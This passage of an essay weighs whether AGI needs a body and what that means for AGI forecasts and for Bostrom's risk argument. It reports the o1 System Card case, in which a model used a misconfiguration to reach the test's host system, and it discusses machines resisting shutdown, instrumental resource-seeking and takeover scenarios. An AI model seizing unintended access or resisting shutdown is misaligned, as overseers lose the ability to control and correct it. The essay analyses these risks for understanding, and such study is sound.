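Some definitions of AGI require a body even if Medlock was wrong that intelligence needs one. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, an online checklist, includes making coffee in a strange kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. A machine without arms fails both, however well it reasons. Suleyman describes AGI as matching human performance "at all tasks", which also seems to include plumbing and surgery. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

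Medlock's claim is only interesting when the test for AGI leaves out physical work, because everyone agrees that an AGI that must fix a sink needs hands. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is therefore the best of these for testing the claim. A machine that met it after training only on text and computer tasks would refute the robot-body and living-body readings.

In 2016, including physical work may have made little difference to forecasts, since researchers thought laundry was much easier for machines than mathematics. Walsh's survey is consistent with this. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for human-level AI was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts. Forecasters who now expect robots to lag behind software have more reason to check whether a survey's definition of human-level AI includes physical work.

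Müller and Bostrom also wondered whether people who favoured embodiment expected human-level AI to take longer. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to it, and the 34.9 percent of respondents who included "embodied systems" did not give noticeably later dates. Only 4.1 percent chose "robotics", so at least seven in eight of those who chose embodied systems did not also choose robotics, and many of them may have had something looser than a robot in mind. But saying that embodied systems "might contribute" is a much weaker claim than Medlock's, which is that there is "little hope" without a body, so the result doesn't show how his supporters would have answered.

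### Giving the thesis a weight

A forecaster doesn't have to accept or reject the thesis outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 30 percent chance that AGI needs a body. They think AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by a certain year if it does need one, and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. Their overall forecast is

$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45$$

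So the thesis lowers the person's forecast from 60 to 45 percent. Each additional ten percentage points of confidence in the thesis lowers the forecast by another five, and the person would have to be 60 percent confident in it to halve the original figure. A moderately plausible objection to early AGI therefore justifies expecting AGI moderately later, but doesn't by itself justify ignoring the possibility that it comes early.

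If the forecaster were certain that AGI requires a body, the overall chance would be only 10 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches its low figure by multiplying the chances of several requirements. It assigns a 40 percent chance to one of them, a new kind of reinforcement learning. This method is sound only if every requirement is necessary, and whether a body is necessary is the disputed point in Medlock's case.

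The same invented numbers show what a delay would teach. If the year passes without AGI, the chance that a body is necessary rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.27}{0.55} \approx 0.49$$

The forecaster should move from 30 to 49 percent, and still not be sure, because AGI might be late for many other reasons.

Forecasters could also count the thesis twice. Experts who gave 2050 may already have allowed for the chance that AI needs a body, and adding a further delay for embodiment to their date assumes that they didn't.

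### Intelligence first, robots afterwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, reverses Medlock's order. He expects AGI to arise first inside data centres, where the lack of bodies and factories then limits what it can do in the world. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gave 2029 as his median date for AGI, compared with 2027 earlier that year. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the project's forecasts had become slightly earlier again by mid-2026. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), all the tracked forecasters who changed their dates between January and April 2026 chose earlier ones.

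Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent software would solve the robot problem itself. It could control existing robots, such as Tesla's Optimus, from a data centre while their owners convert car factories to build more. Before there were enough robots, it could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. He doesn't think robots need to do everything a human body does, just as planes are useful even though they can't heal like birds.

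Medlock's forecast depends on whether AI can take over AI research without a body. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how far this has gone within the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures give the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
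|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. People also still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The pattern of failures is more useful than the averages for judging Medlock's argument. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of job are done entirely on a computer, so the lack of a robot body can't explain the gap. The figures are good evidence that much of AI research needs no robot. They don't show that agents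 can choose worthwhile research directions, which is where a defender of the living-body reading would expect them to fail.

### A date for each reading

The interaction reading hardly changes a forecast, and someone who expected AGI in 2029 or 2050 could keep that date. Developers already train agents by letting them act on computers, and simulated worlds can substitute for physical experience. Simulation also saves time because thousands of copies can run at once. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used this method to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. In August 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that a person or program can explore for a few minutes. A few minutes is far short of the "long-term" relationship Medlock wanted, but making simulations last longer is a software problem.

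On the robot-body reading, AGI has to wait until capable robots exist and a machine has learned from using them. Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion the year before, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, so money is not the obvious obstacle. But the same article says that doubts about putting the robots to work may still prove right. On Metaculus, one factor users list under the forecasting question *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* is that humanoid and four-legged robots are not ready for mass deployment. Driverless taxis operate in ordinary traffic, though Smith's digest points to an analysis of persistent faults that the taxi company Waymo has failed to fix.

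The learning might take less time than the engineering. A reply to the essay on AGI by 2043 points out that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years. If we assume, without forecasting it, that good general-purpose robots exist by 2035, ten years of learning would put AGI at about 2045. Robots that shared what they learned could need less time. Kokotajlo's shortcut doesn't work here because it relies on superintelligent software to improve the robots, and on this reading such software can't exist until the robots do. Weaker AI could still help design them.

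The living-body reading gives no date for AGI, because engineers would have to build a self-maintaining machine and then find out whether general intelligence follows. Forecasters have no trend to extend for such machines, as they do for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Humanoid robots that recharge at a socket and go to a technician for repairs are not obviously a step towards one. Someone confident in this reading should give a very low probability to AGI by 2030, and probably by 2050 too, on any definition that requires the full range of human thinking. Stating those probabilities would turn Medlock's "very far" into a forecast that others could score.

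## What the thesis implies for Bostrom's risk argument

Stephen Hawking had said in a few sentences that he feared AI might end the human race, and Medlock tried to calm that fear with his forecast that AGI is a long way off. Nick Bostrom had argued for the same fear at book length a few months earlier. Medlock never mentions him in these texts, so readers have to infer from the two men's writings how the embodiment thesis bears on Bostrom's argument.

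### Bostrom's argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) took intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A highly intelligent machine could want only to calculate digits of pi, and Bostrom thought such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

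The pi machine becomes dangerous because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means to them, including their own survival, unchanged goals, more intelligence, better technology and more resources. The pi machine would try to get more computers and to avoid being switched off. It might cooperate with people as long as that helped, but if it came to expect more digits from a world without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

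Modest goals don't remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing more important to do.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, added an account of how quickly a machine might pull ahead of humanity once it had reached human level, a period he calls the takeoff:

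$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Human engineers supply most of the effort at first. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. In one of his illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover, but the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times more capable. The illustration makes the generous assumption that improvement keeps getting easier as the machine gets smarter.

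Speed matters because a fast takeoff could leave one project, or one machine, with no serious rival. Bostrom lists the skills such a machine could use: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. It could buy services online, take over laboratory robots or talk people into acting for it. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he wrote, and he thought it could start with just an ordinary screen and a willing human reader.

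### Two standards of intelligence

Bostrom says little about bodies in the book, and mainly when discussing whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer. His list of requirements includes a simulated body and surroundings, so he and Medlock agree that a copied brain needs something to be connected to. But Medlock called the body the missing link, while Bostrom thought a basic virtual world or robot body would be "relatively easy" compared with scanning and modelling the brain.

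Bostrom expected most AIs to be nothing like human minds, but he left open whether the development of machine intelligence would resemble that of flight or fire. The first working aeroplanes didn't flap their wings, whereas people mastered fire by copying fires they found in nature. Medlock's thesis in effect implies that machine intelligence will be like fire, developed by copying intelligence found in nature.

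Medlock and Bostrom also set different standards. Medlock asked when a machine would have human-like intelligence, including a bodily sense of what a cat is, while Bostrom asked when a machine would be good enough at planning and prediction to achieve its goals despite opposition. A machine could meet Bostrom's standard without meeting Medlock's, so Medlock could be right about human-like minds without answering the risk argument. His thesis weakens that argument only if effective planning across most fields also requires a body. Language models' success at abstract reasoning is evidence against this stronger claim, but their poor judgement in open-ended work means it could still be true.

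### A later start, and perhaps a steeper climb

If the stronger claim is true, superintelligence will come later. Bostrom's argument is compatible with a delay, because he separates when machines will reach human level from how fast they will improve afterwards. Someone could expect machines to take a century to reach human level and then only a week to become superintelligent.

The thesis would do more damage if it slowed the takeoff itself. It might, if a machine has to learn through a body, because the physical world doesn't speed up to suit a fast computer. Suppose that half of each 18-month doubling consists of physical experience that nothing can hurry, while the other half shrinks as in Bostrom's illustration. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so it would take

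$$10 \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 17.9 \approx 99 \text{ months}$$

That is a little over eight years, compared with a year and a half. Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, so he would still call this one moderate. But eight years is long enough to pass laws and see early failures.

Engineers have several ways around the limit. Simulated robots can practise far faster than real time, which is how the four-legged robot learned to walk in minutes. Real robots can practise in parallel. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their memories, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. A developer would also have to take only one machine through a bodily childhood, because the next million could be copies that start where it left off.

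These methods don't remove every delay. A thousand robots can collect a thousand years of experience in one year, but none of them will have seen how its own decision turned out a decade later. If a simulation's makers got something wrong, a machine trained in it can also learn the same error. On the living-body reading, even copying might fail, because what an organism learns may be useful only to its own body. Bostrom concedes something similar about the first brain emulations, which he thought could not easily swap memories because they would lack a common format. So the limit is strong on the living-body reading and fairly weak on the others.

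A long delay in giving AI bodies could make the takeoff faster. Bostrom notes that if a single missing insight holds AI back, the system might jump from below human level to far above it once someone supplies that insight. If embodiment is what's missing, developers will spend the intervening years accumulating chips, data and better algorithms, which will be available to the first machine that can use them properly. Medlock's thesis is not enough to tell whether this effect would outweigh the slow pace of bodily learning.

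Better-known doubts about a fast takeoff have nothing to do with bodies. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review of Bostrom's book, collects three of them. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place where one project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. The AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress, which weakens the case for a close link between effort and results. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit all intelligence. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI, but his earlier objection is close to Medlock's 2014 remarks about the complexity of the world and the mind, which would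 have been a better reply to Bostrom than Medlock's point about bodies.

### What a machine with a body would want

In his three texts on AI, Medlock doesn't discuss what an intelligent machine would want. A machine might learn a great deal about the world through its body without coming to care about anyone in it. People have much the same bodies, yet some devote their lives to nursing and others to conquest. The robot-body and interaction readings therefore leave the orthogonality thesis unchanged. The living-body reading implies one exception, because under it every truly intelligent machine has the goal of staying alive.

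That exception makes matters worse. In Bostrom's account, a machine may value its survival only as a means to its goal. The pi machine could accept being replaced by a better pi machine, since the replacement would keep computing digits. Bostrom adds that software agents, which can switch bodies or duplicate themselves, may not mind losing any particular body. People do mind, because most of us value survival for its own sake. A machine built on the living-body plan would too. Its designers would have deliberately built in the resistance to shutdown that Bostrom feared might arise as a side effect, and the machine would resist even if promised a better successor.

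Such a machine would be vulnerable, though, because it would need energy and repairs and might be unable to escape by copying itself to another computer. Its needs might also be limited. An animal stops drinking when it has had enough, and a machine that regulates its battery keeps the charge within a certain range rather than as high as possible. But the paperclip example applies here too, because a machine trying to guarantee its charge in future years has a reason to control the power station.

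Antonio Damasio, whose work supports much of Medlock's essay, has offered a more hopeful view. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors and giving them the job of keeping themselves in good condition. Such a robot would have a stake in what it did, and its sense of how well it was faring might work somewhat as feelings do in animals. Man and Damasio thought a robot that could really feel would behave ethically if its feelings were tied to those of others, so that it felt their pain as its own.

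Naoto Yoshida and Man later tested part of this idea in simulation, in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They trained pairs of simple agents, each of which had to maintain its own internal state. Some agents could observe their partner's state. Others had their own state tied to their partner's, so that it got worse when the partner's did. Across three small environments, agents helped each other only when their states were tied, and not when they were just vulnerable themselves and aware of a partner's distress.

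The result gives Man and Damasio's proposal some support, but it also fits the orthogonality thesis fairly well, because the agents helped only after researchers had built in a reason to help. A much cleverer agent that only wanted to feel well itself might instead cut its tie to the suffering partner, which would relieve its discomfort as surely as helping would. Designers would have to make the machine care about the partner for the partner's sake, which is the unsolved problem Bostrom started with.

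### Danger without a human-like mind

Medlock discussed extinction only in relation to full AI, which he called the "scarier" kind, but he also took several nearer problems seriously. He told the BBC that people in his field had a responsibility to think about all the consequences of their work, good and bad. He gave the example of driverless cars. The law had always dealt with human drivers, but now a machine might have to choose between protecting someone inside the car and someone outside it. In his VentureBeat article, he also raised concerns about the security of personal data as machines analysed more of people's lives.

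These examples show that Medlock never thought a machine had to resemble a person to do harm. A car without general intelligence can kill a pedestrian. The BBC article also quotes Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher at Oxford, on missiles that might look for their own targets. So the dispute with Bostrom is about the scale of harm, specifically whether a machine could cause a catastrophe while lacking most of what Medlock meant by human intelligence.

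Bostrom thought a specialised system could conceivably become superhuman at one strategically important skill while remaining poor at others. He lists hacking among these skills, and a test that went wrong provided an early, small example.

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes the case. A version of the o1 model was supposed to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text, but a bug had stopped that computer from starting. The model searched the network and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the system running the test. It used that access to start a new copy of the practice computer that displayed the text.

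OpenAI saw elements of instrumental convergence in this. The model had a task to finish, found more access that would help, and took it. It did so without a body or any need to keep itself alive. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting.

So software without a body can find and use an opening that its testers left by accident. This weakens any reassurance about hacking that relies on the robot-body or living-body reading. The example is consistent with the interaction reading, since OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, but that reading offers little reassurance anyway.

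The incident doesn't show that AI could kill everyone. Getting into a computer falls far short of overpowering states that have armies and can cut off electricity, and an AI that got rid of people would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence would invent the manufacturing technology to build what it needed. This is among the most speculative parts of his argument, and a shortage of capable robots would matter most here. A machine that depends on human workers has a strong reason to keep them alive, though it might still try to control them.

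Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on its board, thinks losing control of AI is already a near-term danger. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to Patel's introduction, Christiano also argues that humans could have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. These are one expert's judgements, made in a personal capacity, and they are far more alarming than most published forecasts. But they show that some people who have worked on these systems expect the lack of a body to do little to reduce the danger.

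### Is distance a reason to wait?

Even if Medlock is right that dangerous AI is decades away, it might still be sensible to begin work on safety now. In the preface to his book, Bostrom says that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being close, and that superintelligence seemed only "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. Brundage complained that newspaper critics kept missing this. They pointed to the limits of current AI as though that refuted Bostrom, who had claimed that safety might be hard enough to need decades of research.

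The best argument for waiting is that early researchers may prepare for the wrong machine. Bostrom's book has long passages on brain emulation and on programmers writing a goal into a "seed AI" that improves itself. Developers instead trained models on human writing, and those models learned a lot about human values, even if they don't reliably act on it. If the eventual danger comes from self-maintaining robots, which nobody yet knows how to build, today's work on language models could prove just as misdirected. Brundage observed that none of the book's better solutions was close to usable. Driverless cars and leaked data harm people now, and spending on a remote danger leaves less money for these problems, where regulators can learn from each accident.

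The best case against waiting starts with the size of the possible loss. Someone who finds Medlock fairly persuasive might still, to use invented numbers, see a 10 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within twenty years and a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone if it does. That makes a 1 percent chance of extinction, which in a population of eight billion is an expected loss of 80 million lives. This justifies a good deal of effort, provided the effort does some good. Bostrom also thought that humanity would get only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence would stop anyone from correcting it, whereas engineers can learn from a car's first crash.

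So the disagreement depends largely on whether early work helps. The record since 2014 is mixed. In 2017, the year of Medlock's Aeon essay, Christiano and others published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, and tested it on video games and simulated robots. Developers later used this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, so safety research done years before the systems it was meant for did prove useful. But according to Patel, Christiano now thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Nearly a decade of further work hasn't been enough, which is a reason to wish more people had started sooner.

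Bostrom has meanwhile become more impatient for superintelligence. "It's all happening now," he said of AI progress in 2025, as Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports. The following year, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with its help, then launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

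$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the machine could extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

The calculation counts only people alive today, leaving out the future generations that extinction would prevent, who had been central to Bostrom's earlier concern. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that choosing a date all things considered would mean weighing other important factors too. Even within these limits, for many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

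Bostrom's model also helps to settle whether the delay that Medlock's argument implies would be beneficial. During a delay, people go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. The delay is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster falls in the meantime, and the risk falls only if someone works on it. If machines need bodies, humanity gets a delay of perhaps decades without having to negotiate a pause. If people took that as a reason to put off safety work, the deaths would continue without any reduction in the risk.
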